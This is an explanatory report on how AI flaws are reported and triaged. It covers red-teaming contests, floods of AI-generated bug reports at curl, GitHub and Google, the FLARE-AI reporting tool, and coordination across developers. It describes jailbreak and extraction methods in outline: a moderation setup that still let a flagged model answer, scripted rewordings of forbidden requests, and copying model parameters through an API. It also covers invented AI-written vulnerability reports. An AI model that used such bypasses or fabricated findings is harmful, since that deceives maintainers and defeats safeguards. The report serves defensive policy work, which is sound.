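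Judges have even more to decide when a model card is vague. McGregor, Anoke and Judd point out that a company cannot tell from WildGuard's published benchmark scores whether the model could replace human moderators of English-language posts in South Africa.

Cattell similarly concludes in the DEF CON almanac that the public can't properly red-team a model when the documentation of its purpose is fragmented and the evaluations are inadequate. He wants a report to combine a narrative with statistical proof that the safeguards are too easy to bypass in an in-scope situation.

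McGregor and colleagues describe two ways to write clearer cards. Under *denylisting*, which GRT2 used, the developer allows every use and rules out those that turn out to be unsafe. Under *allowlisting*, the developer names the uses it supports and treats all others as unsupported. Safety engineers already do something similar when they gather evidence that a system is safe for a specific use. Allowlisting would make reports easier to judge, but a company that sells a chatbot as a general assistant is unlikely to publish a short list, and customers would ignore one if it did. McGregor and colleagues expect the best solution to combine the two.

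### The model or the system around it

While processing the reports, the GRT2 panel found that its own setup was causing some of the failures. When WildGuard flagged a request, the system prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, rather than sending the user a fixed refusal, so OLMo could still answer. This was more permissive than the panel had expected and made jailbreaks easier. Participants could not see how the two models worked together, and many of their reports directly or indirectly reflected this arrangement.

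A judge could locate such a fault by running the same prompts on OLMo alone, checking which ones WildGuard flags, and then running them again with a fixed refusal. If WildGuard flags the requests and the fixed refusal blocks them, the problem lies in how the organizers connected the models. Another company that uses OLMo and WildGuard may not have the problem. The finder usually cannot run this test on a commercial chatbot, so a program should not reject a report for blaming the wrong component.

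The mix-up is a practical reason for the framework's rule that a model card must cover the whole system. Singapore's contest has also moved toward testing whole systems. Its first edition tested the models themselves, but in the latest, more than 80 participants from 14 countries looked for data leaks in AI applications, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026).

### Standards in later contests

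In August 2025, OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for new flaws in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model. The contest had more than 5,900 participants and over 600 places in its final ranking, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025). The judges included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

In Sculley, Marks and Howard (2025), *Red-Teaming Challenge*, each team could submit up to five findings, and judges scored each finding from 0 to 10 on severity, breadth, novelty, reproducibility and methodological insight. For reproducibility, a finding that worked only after manual adjustments scored 1, one with a fully scripted and predictable test scored 5, and one with an automatic demonstration across several variations scored 10. The model being tested, gpt-oss-20b, is open-weight, so the judges could test the exact version the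 finder had used.

The scoring system is good for ranking findings but less useful to a program deciding whether a single report is valid, because it sets no minimum score and does not compare the failure rate with anything the developer has promised. The breadth score also goes up to 10 for harm that could reach billions of users, and a finder can only guess how many users a harm could reach when people run the model on their own computers.

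AI Village announced Generative Red Team 3 for DEF CON in August 2025, with bounties for people who show that the evaluations behind a model card are incomplete or wrong. This would address the problem with GRT2's consistency category, but AI Village's program page still has only the announcement and no results.

The African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge, which took entries in March and April 2026, used AI models as judges. The organizers describe the process in *Final Scores Are Live* (meganomaly, 2026). Participants submitted 42,329 attacks. Software removed invalid entries and near-duplicates, and two AI models graded the rest on a 20-point scale, with Claude Sonnet breaking ties. The models assessed whether the attack was valid, the evidence showed a failure, the participant had classified it correctly, and the attack was more than trivial or reflected a specific culture. The organizers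 then checked that each attack worked reliably on the target model. They put 4,216 attacks, in 18 African languages and mixtures of them, into a public benchmark.

About 10% of the attacks therefore survived, though many of the others were duplicates, not false claims. Software is good at repeating an attack, but judging whether an answer is offensive in a particular African language is much harder, and the AI judges may have the same gaps in these languages as the models they were grading. The post does not compare their verdicts with those of native speakers, so it is unclear how often they were wrong.

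## Whether open programs can handle the volume of reports

A developer that invites everyone to report every kind of flaw may get more reports than its staff can read. AI developers publish little about their backlogs of reports, so the best evidence comes from ordinary software. In 2026, language models made it easy for almost anyone to search code for faults and write up the results, and several established reporting programs could not keep up.

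### The curl project

curl is a free tool and code library for moving data over the internet. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion, in devices such as phones, cars and televisions. Daniel Stenberg founded the project, works on it full time, and has written about its security reports in unusual detail.

At first, the problem was reports that AI had made up. In the slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg describes one that cited a nonexistent function, a crash that never happened and an invented debugger session. Stenberg (2025) wrote in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025* that curl had received six reports that week. Two were clearly AI slop (worthless machine-written text) and one described a real problem. But AI tools had also found all three of the vulnerabilities then awaiting publication.

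curl stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026, which Stenberg called "an attempt to reduce the terror reporting". By then, fewer than 5% of reports were turning out to be vulnerabilities, as Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) note in *Copilot or Culprit?*.

Ending the payments did not reduce the volume. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* in April that reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. But the invented ones had almost disappeared, and the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered to 15% or 16%, slightly above its 2024 level. AI tools were also getting better, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from ending the payments. By late May, curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate.

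Better reports take longer to handle. Someone has to verify the claim, judge its severity, write a patch, work out which versions have the fault, draft an advisory and correspond with the finder. According to Stenberg's slides, this takes hours to days per issue, although the fix itself is usually quick. He was already working 50-hour weeks, and in May he wrote that he might have to cut back.

Many of the reports describe real bugs that do not threaten security. In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source code for vulnerabilities, sent curl a batch of 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Over the year, about 43% of reports were ordinary bugs. Duplicates are also common because several people run the same tools on the same code, but Stenberg gives no count of them.

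The queue also contained one of the worst curl vulnerabilities in a long time, which the project would have missed if it had stopped reading its reports. In rare conditions, the flaw let a malicious server run code on the machine of someone uploading a file. An Anthropic researcher reported it on September 15 with a complete environment for reproducing the attack, and Stenberg writes that the team confirmed it within hours.

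curl tried two ways to get relief. It accepted no vulnerability reports at all in July, apart from those of paying customers. Stenberg (2026) describes the month as possibly the project's best decision in a long while, though nobody yet knows whether attackers benefited. Then, from October 26, curl asked finders to file minor vulnerabilities on its public issue tracker and to report only serious ones privately. More than 90% of submissions fall below the "high" severity level, and the team can usually tell this quickly. Stenberg doesn't expect public handling to reduce the work per report, only to spread it among more people. It also gives attackers slightly longer to exploit minor faults.

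### GitHub and Google

curl has a small team and no corporate owner, but companies with large security staffs have also limited their programs. In July 2026, GitHub (2026), which hosts software projects, said that its bounty program faced a growing queue and split it in two. An invitation-only program pays from $1,000 for a minor finding to $30,000 or more for a critical one. To qualify, a researcher needs one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. The public program pays between $250 and $10,000. That cut public rewards by at least half at every level, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026).

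GitHub also restricted submissions from people without a sufficient record on the bounty platform HackerOne, to reduce "low-effort and AI-generated reports". Newcomers get up to four initial submissions. GitHub says the restriction "isn't a wall against new researchers".

In March, Google told finders to supply stronger proof of flaws in its open-source software, such as a reproduction in its automated testing service OSS-Fuzz or a patch that the project had already accepted, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). On October 1, it stopped accepting new reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bug bounty program. Google blamed "a significant rise in automated submissions", most of them invalid, according to Markovic's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026). It still accepts supply chain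 reports, which concern how the software is built and distributed, according to Poireault's *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (2026). Google has promised an update in early 2027.

Google's description seems to conflict with Stenberg's view that invented reports have practically disappeared. Google offered rewards of up to $31,337 and curl offered none, so Google may well have attracted more careless submissions. The two may also classify reports differently. About 85% of curl's reports in April were not confirmed vulnerabilities, and a bounty program could call the same mix mostly invalid. Google has not published a breakdown that would show whether either explanation is right.

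### How typical these cases are

In an informal poll on social media, maintainers of more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they were seeing the same trend. Liu and colleagues provide firmer evidence. They used a language model to classify almost 121,000 bug reports that 101 open-source projects had received since the start of 2024, had a second model repeat the work, and resolved disagreements by hand. The share of reports with visible AI involvement rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026, while the total number of reports stayed fairly stable.

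The surge therefore seems to be mainly in security reports. According to Stenberg's slides, curl has also seen no such increase in ordinary issues or proposed code changes. This is mildly encouraging for a program that accepts every kind of flaw, since most of its scope would lie outside security. But people had little to gain from mass-producing ordinary bug reports, and that could change if a program paid for them.

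When maintainers reached a verdict, reports involving AI were about as likely to be valid as others from the same project and quarter. The larger problem was the share of AI-involved reports without a clear verdict, which rose from 43% in 2024 to 52% in the first nine months of 2026 and was 62% for bugs that AI had discovered by itself. These figures come from public trackers, so they exclude most privately reported vulnerabilities. They also miss AI use that left no trace.

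### What carries over to AI flaws

Stenberg's slides include an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes each, an engineer's time to review them would cost $128,000, or about $36 per finding. Reports about AI behavior are probably even cheaper to produce, because the finder doesn't need to scan any code. A script can send a chatbot one forbidden request in a thousand wordings overnight and submit every success as a separate jailbreak.

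Such reports can also be harder to judge. One test run is often enough to tell whether a crash in curl is real, but not whether a chatbot's answers are biased. Stenberg advises people who report bugs in code to attach a patch, but someone who reports bias in a chatbot cannot.

The AI developer has a large advantage in that it runs the model and can repeat the finder's prompts automatically. It also has more freedom to set aside minor reports. Stenberg writes that curl cannot simply dismiss low-severity vulnerabilities, because the CVE program has an appeals process and someone else would assign the identifier. No comparable body can overrule an AI developer that closes a report about biased images, which saves the developer work but leaves the finder with no way to appeal.

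Large AI developers also have far more money and staff than curl, which weakens the objection that they could not read the reports. But Google's freeze shows that a rich company may still decide a program is not worth its engineers' time.

### Ways to limit the load

Developers can reduce the work in several ways, and each makes reporting harder or less rewarding for somebody.

| Method | Main cost to the developer | Finders it could shut out |
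|---|---|---|
| Reputation tiers | Tracking records and reading newcomers' trial reports | Newcomers with many findings |
| Required reproduction data | Tools that help finders record prompts and settings | Users who saw a failure once and kept no record |
| Automated replay | Computing time and a test system to maintain | Finders whose flaw depends on a long chat, saved memories or a live website |
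| Grouping duplicates | Staff to check doubtful matches | Finders of a rare variant that resembles a known flaw |
| Paying only for systematic findings | Reviewers who understand statistics | People who cannot afford hundreds of trials |
| Unpaid intake beside a narrow bounty | Reading reports that earn nothing | Finders who live on bounties |

**Reputation tiers** could exclude many useful people, since most of curl's reports come from people who have never submitted one to the project before. GitHub reduces this problem by allowing four trial reports. A lawyer who notices that a chatbot confirms invented cases as real may only ever file one report, so the limit mainly restricts newcomers who submit in bulk. Those newcomers can open more accounts, though, and an identity check to prevent this would exclude people who need to remain anonymous. A record in security is also weak evidence that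 someone can recognize a dangerous drug dose.

A milder form of this remedy would limit how many reports one finder can have open. Most of curl's queue in early September came from a single AI security company, Aisle, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] September 5, 2026*. Stenberg advises anyone with several findings to ask the project whether it would prefer separate reports, a selected list or a slower pace. An AI developer could make that a rule without turning away anyone with a single flaw to report.

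Reproduction data is a better filter than good writing. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) observes that a well-written report used to suggest careful analysis, but now it is hard to tell whether a well-structured report describes a real vulnerability. Liu and colleagues found that AI help with reproducing a bug was associated with 2.25 times the odds of a valid report, after adjusting for factors such as the project and date. AI help with writing the report made no significant difference. Careful finders may be more likely to reproduce bugs, so the study does not prove that requiring reproduction would improve reports.

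The evidence also has to be checkable. Maintainers rejected 23.5% of explicitly AI-generated reproduction materials, compared with 5.1% of others. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, accepts only reports that finders have verified by hand and can prove with screenshots, according to heise online's *Due to AI*. A screenshot of a chatbot is easy to fake, and even a real one does not show how many attempts came before it. A log of every prompt, answer and setting would be more useful, but a job applicant who suspects a hiring model is biased may have only a rejection letter.

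Automated replay would catch fabricated logs before anyone spent time on them. Suppose a report contains 20 prompts, the developer runs each one 25 times, and each answer costs half a cent to generate. The replay costs $2.50, while half an hour of an engineer's time costs $36 in the Contrast Security example. The engineer then needs to read only the reports whose results the replay reproduces.

Replay can confirm that the model gives the reported answers, but it doesn't show whether they are harmful. At curl, too, the hard part is often deciding whether a real fault matters. A failed replay doesn't prove the finder wrong, since the developer may have changed the model in the meantime. The program should return the report with the replay results and let the finder respond.

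Bounty platforms are also starting to automate more of the assessment of reports. HackerOne has introduced AI agents to help customers validate findings, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Open-source maintainers have been slower to adopt AI, which was visibly involved in only 3.4% of their replies in 2026. A program that lets a model close reports would need to guard against prompt injections in those reports.

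Grouping duplicates is especially valuable for jailbreaks. If one change to a filter blocks a thousand wordings of the same forbidden request, an analyst can treat them as one flaw. Duplicates are still worth counting, because reports of the same false medical advice from ten unconnected users suggest that the model gives it often, whereas ten reports of the same crash in curl add little to the first. The software should therefore attach later reports to the first one instead of deleting them. It should also let finders object to a match, since a failure in Thai may look like a known failure in English but need a different fix.

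**Paying only for systematic findings** removes the reward for submitting many rewordings of the same attack. The DEF CON judges moved in this direction when they stopped paying $50 for individual jailbreaks. But finders then have to pay for the trials themselves, so developers that want statistical evidence should offer free access to the model for testing.

**Unpaid intake** lets a developer keep reading reports without promising to pay for each one. When the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund for open-source projects, paused its payouts, the Node.js project continued to accept and triage reports without rewards, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Nextcloud also suspended payment but still credits finders. curl's experience suggests that an unpaid channel can receive as many reports as a paid one, so it needs replay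 and grouping too.

Even with all these measures, ordinary users who lack logs need somewhere to report. A developer could accept their accounts through a simple form, use software to look for clusters, and have staff read a random sample. If 3% of the reports described the same problem, a sample of 100 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Staff could easily miss a rarer problem, so the form should let users mark a report as urgent, and credible claims of serious harm should go straight to a person.

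## What a report should contain and how it can reach every affected party

A developer can replay a finder's prompts automatically only if the report includes them and identifies the model they were run on. Three researchers estimate in a post on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's website that entering those details on a dozen organizations' separate forms could take a day or more.

Elaine Zhu, Avijit Ghosh and Shayne Longpre led the work on FLARE-AI, a free, open-source website where a finder writes one report that can go to many recipients. The team designed it after comparing 12 reporting systems and consulting 49 experts from 32 organizations. Their paper is the most detailed study so far of what an AI flaw report should contain.

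### Twelve reporting systems compared

Four of the systems belong to developers and accept reports only about the developer's own products. The other eight cover any company's AI. Four of these are the forms from CERT/CC and from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, MITRE's ATLAS, which collects attacks on AI, and Mozilla's bounty platform 0DIN. The AI Incident Database, AVID and AIAAIC are public databases. The eighth is a reporting framework from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. Some governments use it internally, but it has no public form yet.

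| Reporting system | Required fields | All fields | Anonymous reports | Process for sharing reports | Route to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (HackerOne) | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google (AI bounty program) | 8–9 | 10–12 | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI (content reports) | 6–9 | 12–15 | No | No | No |
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | 4 | 7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
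| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 | No | Yes | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | No | Yes | No |
| AVID | 6 | 13–19 | No | No | Yes |
| Mozilla 0DIN | 9 | 10 | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | Yes | No | Yes |
| AIAAIC | 9 | 10 | No | No | Yes |
| OECD framework | 7 | 29 | No | Yes | Yes |

Where a field count is given as a range, some fields appear only after certain answers. The shortest form has 7 fields and the longest has 53, but the number of fields is a crude measure of effort because writing good reproduction steps in one box can take longer than choosing from 20 menus.

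Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports. CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, for example, lets finders use a pseudonym and suggests a free webmail account to those who don't want to share their usual address. Nine systems offer a route to publication, and eight have a process for sharing reports with other organizations.

That last figure overstates how common coordination is. It includes three of the four developers' forms, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. The researchers last opened the forms between July 2025 and January 2026, so the comparison also leaves out newer channels such as OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty.

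From the comparison and the consultations, Longpre and colleagues identify five problems:

- Finders don't know which channels exist or what happens after they submit a report. Many AI researchers had never heard of OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels, and fewer still knew of coordinators such as CERT/CC.
- The scope of each form is hard to work out, and the categories don't match. Google defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three in its bounty program. AIAAIC and the OECD each have their own list of harms.
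- Most forms omit details that analysts need, such as the version of the model.
- Reports rarely travel beyond the first recipient, and no common format exists for passing them on.
- Few forms tell finders what to do about material that is illegal to possess.

Recipients also want to know whether a flaw is already public, since a jailbreak circulating on social media is more urgent than one only the finder knows about. Of the 12 systems, only CERT/CC's and Google's include this question.

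### Filling in a FLARE-AI report

The FLARE-AI form has eight steps, starting with the three yes-or-no questions about harm, malicious use and child sexual abuse material. The answers to the first two lead to one of four report types. A flaw that has harmed nobody and is of no use to a malicious person becomes a hazard report, as with the biased image generator. If a malicious person could use the flaw but nobody has, it becomes a vulnerability report. The invented cases in Mata v. Avianca would be a real-world incident, because they did harm without an attacker. Harm from a flaw that an attacker could exploit is a security incident. (The paper names the four types without spelling out which answers lead to which, but this is the natural reading.)

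The questions mean finders don't have to learn the field's vocabulary. For example, Churilov's unregistered package names count as a hazard under the paper's definitions. But a finder would say that a malicious person could use them, and so would end up with a vulnerability report, which FLARE-AI suggests sending to a security coordinator.

In the second step, the finder enters contact details and selects the affected system, or "unknown". Later steps show only the fields that fit the earlier answers, so a finder who sees no possibility of malicious use is not asked about attackers. The form also displays the selected system's usage policies, in case the flaw breaks one of them. This part was relabelled from "policy violations" to "potential policy violations" because some of the experts thought the original sounded like an admission of wrongdoing by the finder.

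A report must have six fields: the system, the classification, a description, the kinds of impact, the time and an identifier for the finder. Optional fields bring the total to as many as 30 and include reproduction steps, statistics, supporting files, the finder's location and any plans to publish. The finder can also rate severity separately for individuals and for society. Academic researchers asked for this because a chatbot's flattery may do little harm to one user but a great deal across millions.

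The paper is inconsistent about anonymity. It requires the finder's identifier but says elsewhere that contact details are optional. Both could be true if the identifier is a code that hides the finder's identity, and the paper does describe scrambling identifiers this way. But its example report contains an ordinary email address, so a finder who needs anonymity should check the finished file before sending it.

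In the last step, the finder downloads the report and can choose recipients from a list where FLARE-AI has preselected the likely ones. The website keeps no copy by default. A finder who prefers to contact developers personally can stop after the download.

### A report that software can read

FLARE-AI produces the report as a JSON file, a text file that pairs labels with values, such as "severity" with "high". Software can sort thousands of these files by severity without interpreting prose. A second version, JSON-LD, adds links to shared definitions so different organizations' software can match reports about the same model or kind of harm.

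The paper's example report describes an attack in which an outsider copied part of a commercial model's parameters by querying its public API. The table follows the report's main fields.

| Field | Entry in the example | What a recipient can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Name and description | A title with the developer and model, then a paragraph about what the finder copied | Understand the problem quickly |
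| Identifier and date | A unique code; September 18, 2025 | Refer to the same report as everyone else |
| AI system | OpenAI, GPT-3.5-Turbo, with a link to its documentation | Find the responsible developer |
| Severity and prevalence | High; uncommon | Rank the report against others |
| Classification | Harm has occurred; malicious use is possible; no child sexual abuse material | Choose a team |
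| Policy violation | The expectation that a model's internals stay secret, and possibly the terms of service | Check the claim against the developer's rules |
| Affected parties and harm | Developers and organizations; loss of proprietary information | Decide whom to warn |
| Author | An email address | Ask questions |
| Security details | An outsider with ordinary query access, who found the flaw by testing | Judge who else could do it |
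| Evidence | A summary of the method; the code is in separate files | Reproduce the attack |
| Disclosure plan | Publication within 1 to 30 days; OpenAI and a flaw database as channels | Plan a fix before that date |
| Raw report | A complete copy of the finder's answers | Read the report without JSON-LD software |

Software that reads a report's fields can get wrong or incomplete information even when every field is filled in. The system field in this example lists only GPT-3.5-Turbo, but according to the description, the finder copied an entire component from two other OpenAI models, so a search by system for either of those would miss the report. The field also groups ChatGPT, the programming interface and OpenAI's testing page together, so it doesn't identify which one the finder used. The impact field contains only the word "documented", which isn't an impact. The example is just an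 illustration, but the people who wrote it had designed the form, and ordinary users will make more mistakes. It would be worth having software compare the fields with the description before a report goes out.

Language models also weaken the case for a special format, because they can turn an ordinary email into labelled fields in seconds. But they cannot supply facts that the finder left out. A structured form's more lasting benefit is probably to remind finders to record details such as the model version while they still can.

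FLARE-AI is also meant to convert reports automatically into the formats used by other organizations, including CERT/CC, CISA and AVID. For security flaws, the report includes fields that a CVE entry needs, covering the type of weakness and its effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability. A report about the image generator would leave these fields blank. Conversion can therefore save a finder from retyping a report, but a security organization can still reject a flaw outside its scope.

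### Details that speed up a fix

Suppose someone using Cursor, a coding tool that offers several companies' models, gets Claude to write malware and files a report that identifies the system only as "Claude". An analyst at Anthropic tries the same prompt on the company's own website, sees a refusal and closes the report.

Without the **model version** and **access route**, the analyst could not have known what to test. Claude comes in several model families and versions, and in modes such as extended thinking. People reach it through Anthropic's website, its programming interface or other companies' products, and each route can add its own instructions and filters, so a prompt that fails on one may work on another. With both details, the analyst can test the right model, identify the instructions and filters around it, and get an indication of whether Anthropic or Cursor needs to make the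 change.

A **session identifier** is a code that the developer can use to find a particular conversation in its logs. The logs may contain the exact model, its settings and every earlier message, including details the finder never saw. If DeepSeek had kept the records, such a code could have settled which model produced the odd responses Churilov got from it. Developers asked Longpre and colleagues for something easier than typing the code into a box, such as an automatically generated link.

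A session identifier is useless once the developer has deleted its logs, and a conversation in another company's product may be traceable only in that company's records. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the developer has no log, so the finder has to record the exact model file and settings. A session identifier can also lead the developer to the account that held the conversation, so a finder who wants to stay anonymous may have to leave it out and accept a slower investigation.

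Developers also asked for the finder's country because their legal obligations vary by location. They cited the European Union's Digital Services Act as one reason.

### Short forms and detailed reports

Security researchers warned that requiring many fields on the report form would discourage people from reporting flaws. But developers wanted enough detail to reproduce a flaw and send it to the right team, and coordinators wanted to know which other agencies or companies the finder had already told.

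Asking finders more questions does not always produce more information. In one field, the finder can say what caused the flaw, such as the training data or the developer's hidden instructions. Academic researchers pointed out that an outsider often cannot know this, particularly with a closed model. A guess could be worse than leaving the field blank if it leads an engineer to look in the wrong place.

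Longpre and colleagues chose few required fields and many optional ones, and highlighted those that would help most. They combined menus with text boxes so that software can sort the common cases and finders can still describe something new. This seems a sensible compromise for people who would otherwise not report at all. But reproduction steps are optional, so a finder could complete all six required fields by writing that a chatbot "was racist" on a certain date, which would give an analyst little to work with.

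A recipient who needs more information usually writes back to the finder. But if the finder has sent the report to ten developers and each replies with its own questions, answering them takes up much of the time the single form saved. If the finder is anonymous, the developers may have no way to reach them. Longpre and colleagues accept that some recipients will need more information than one form can reasonably collect.

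A better rule would make the required detail depend on the claim. Someone who says a model fails 10% of the time should have to give the number of trials, as the judges at DEF CON insisted. Someone who once saw a chatbot give dangerous medical advice should only have to say what they asked and what it answered. The form already adapts to answers about malicious use, so it could also adapt to the type of claim.

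### Child sexual abuse material

For most flaws, a good report includes the harmful output, and the finder repeats the prompt to measure how often it produces that output. Neither step is safe when a model produces child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic, because even the evidence may be illegal. Repeating the prompt could create more of the material, and a tool that forwards reports could send it to every organization on its list.

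Longpre and colleagues report that only one of the 12 forms, the AI Incident Database's, gives guidance on this. Google also directs researchers to a separate process for illegal content.

FLARE-AI refers finders of such material to specialist authorities. Child safety experts named the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain, which have procedures for receiving evidence that a software company or volunteer database should not hold. A finder might overlook the opening question, so warnings also appear later if they select a related category. At first only "sexualization" triggered these warnings, but the experts pointed out that people might choose "harms to children" or a human rights category instead.

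If only the specialist organization hears about the case, the developer may not learn that its model has the flaw. Some of the child safety experts therefore proposed sending one report with the full evidence to the authorities and a second, with the sensitive material removed, through FLARE-AI. Some suggested that the second report have no text boxes, only fixed fields that identify the model and record that the finder flagged this risk.

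It is unclear how much of this proposal FLARE-AI adopted, because the paper says in one place that the system blocks these reports entirely and in another that it restricts what they may contain. A second report with fixed fields seems better than a complete block, if lawyers confirm it is safe to send. It should go to the developer rather than to a public database, where a list of such models could help offenders.

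### One report for several developers

A finder whose jailbreak works on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would select all three systems on the form. FLARE-AI would then list the three developers as recipients, along with coordinators and databases that handle that kind of flaw. The finder could remove any of them before sending. Under the paper's design, FLARE-AI sends the report through a direct software connection if the recipient has one and by email otherwise. Developers receive the full technical details, while incident databases receive only the public information. The report includes the finder's publication plan, so every developer can work toward the same date.

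This gets the report to every developer the finder knows about. If a fourth company's model has the same flaw but the finder never tested that model, FLARE-AI has no basis for adding the company. Lauren McIlvenny, who advised the project and works at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, says that finders are "not looking across all the vendors and third-party integrators" (Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*). Someone still has to try the prompts on other models, and a coordinator is better placed than most finders to do it.

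Churilov's package names would be even harder to report to everyone affected. FLARE-AI could send the names to all four developers, but the paper's description of recipients doesn't include the registries that could block them. Longpre and colleagues also leave to future work the flaws that spread through shared training data.

A report is more likely to leak if it goes to more organizations. If each of 12 recipients had a hypothetical, independent 1% chance of leaking a jailbreak before the publication date, the probability of at least one leak would be about 11%. A finder with a dangerous jailbreak should therefore probably send the full method only to the developers of affected models and tell everyone else that a report exists. Worthless reports would spread just as easily, and each would take up an analyst's time at every company that received it.

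Not storing reports also reduces the risk of theft, since a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract thieves. But it limits what the website can do. Knight (2026), in *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*, compares FLARE-AI to Downdetector, a site that displays live counts of complaints about internet outages. A website that keeps no reports cannot show such counts or tell a finder that 50 people have already reported the same flaw. The paper also describes connections through which recipients could search for reports and send status updates to finders. These connections require someone to keep the reports, and the paper does not explain how that fits with storing nothing.

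### Promised and working connections

The launch post of July 1, 2026, calls the website a demo, describes delivery as "not fully active", and says that only a few organizations have agreed to receive reports directly. For the others, the finder gets a file and a list of suggested recipients and has to send the report themselves. The paper, by contrast, describes automatic delivery in the present tense and says that finders can choose from dozens of recipients.

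Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design, but that doesn't commit the companies to reading the reports they receive. The paper says several of the organizations involved have committed to connecting their systems, but the launch post doesn't name the ones that already accept reports.

FLARE-AI's best-documented connection is to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to handle vulnerability reports. According to Carnegie Mellon, an engineer at the institute built the link. CERT/CC's staff and the institute's AI security team review the reports that arrive through it, arrange disclosure with the affected companies when warranted, and can issue CVE identifiers. Neither Carnegie Mellon nor the launch post gives the number of reports received this way, so the extent of FLARE-AI's use since its release is unknown.

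A tool that submits reports automatically needs updating when a recipient changes platforms. According to a notice on CERT/CC's reporting form, CISA would open its own platform, VINCE-NT, in September 2026, and all reports meant for CISA must go through it after November 17. After that date, a report sent only to the older VINCE would reach CERT/CC, but the finder could not expect CISA to act on it.

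In August 2026, after the launch, an industry group also proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a confidential channel for reporting AI security incidents, misbehavior by agents and near misses. The group would analyze the reports and notify affected parties. It had more than 120 members, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Hugging Face, where Ghosh works, helped lead the drafting, which may make it easier to connect the two systems. If they aren't connected, finders would have to report to SAFE separately.

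A common standard would help more than any single website, because developers could keep their own forms and still exchange reports. The international standards body ISO is working on one for AI incidents. Knight reports that a bill introduced in the US House in June 2026 would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for reporting AI flaws. FLARE-AI's code is open, so anyone could adapt it to whichever standard prevails.

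### Evidence that the tool helps

Longpre and colleagues do not yet know whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs, and leave both questions to future research. Their evidence comes from consultations between June and August 2025, in which security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had already found and described what got in their way. The team then fixed problems such as confusing terms and missing "unknown" options.

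This is a good way to improve a form, but the paper does not compare the new form with existing ones or state how long a report takes to complete. The participants were also unusually well prepared. Academics were the largest group, with 14 of the 49 experts, and most of the organizations were North American or European. The paper lists no group of ordinary users, although the website invites anyone to report.

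Outside experts have supported FLARE-AI, with some reservations. Jessica Ji of CSET told Knight that it was "really good" and agreed that existing channels are fragmented. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence PBC, thought many developers could find it useful, but warned that such projects can attract a flood of minor reports and need the backing of credible organizations.

Researchers could test the FLARE-AI form with a fairly cheap experiment. They could give volunteers the same set of known flaws, randomly assign each volunteer to FLARE-AI or a developer's own form, and count how many finish. Analysts who didn't know which form each volunteer had used could then try to reproduce the flaws from the reports. Measuring the effect on repairs would be harder, because only the developers know when a report arrived and when they changed the model.

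## Who should coordinate reports across developers

When someone reports a flaw to several AI developers at once, each may test it alone, fix it at its own pace and publish when it likes, and none has to check whether any other company has the same flaw. A coordinator confirms which companies are affected, gets them to agree on a publication date, and deals with any that deny the problem. No single body does all of this for AI flaws, though several do parts of it.

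### Why developers rarely warn each other

Longpre and colleagues partly blame competition for developers' failure to warn each other about flaws. A developer that warns its rivals admits that its own model failed and gives them the results of its testing for free. It may not know which rivals have the flaw, and its agreement with the finder may forbid it to share the report. Its lawyers may also worry about antitrust law, which restricts some kinds of cooperation between competitors.

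A developer has little incentive to warn other companies about a flaw, either before or after fixing it. Before the fix, any other company that learns of the flaw might leak it. After the fix, the developer's own users are safe and a rival's problem does it little harm. It therefore has a selfish reason to send a warning only if it expects warnings in return, or if the flaw is so dangerous that an attack through a rival's model would hurt the whole industry.

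### Five developers and one early publication

Suppose a finder discovers a prompt that makes two chatbots write working malware and reports it to a coordinator. The coordinator tests other companies' chatbots, finds three more that comply, and contacts all five developers on the same day. Developers A, B, C and D expect to need 10, 20, 30 and 40 days for a fix. Developer E will need 60, partly because it begins by denying that the behavior is a flaw. The coordinator proposes publishing on day 45, which gives the other four time to finish and keeps E from delaying publication.

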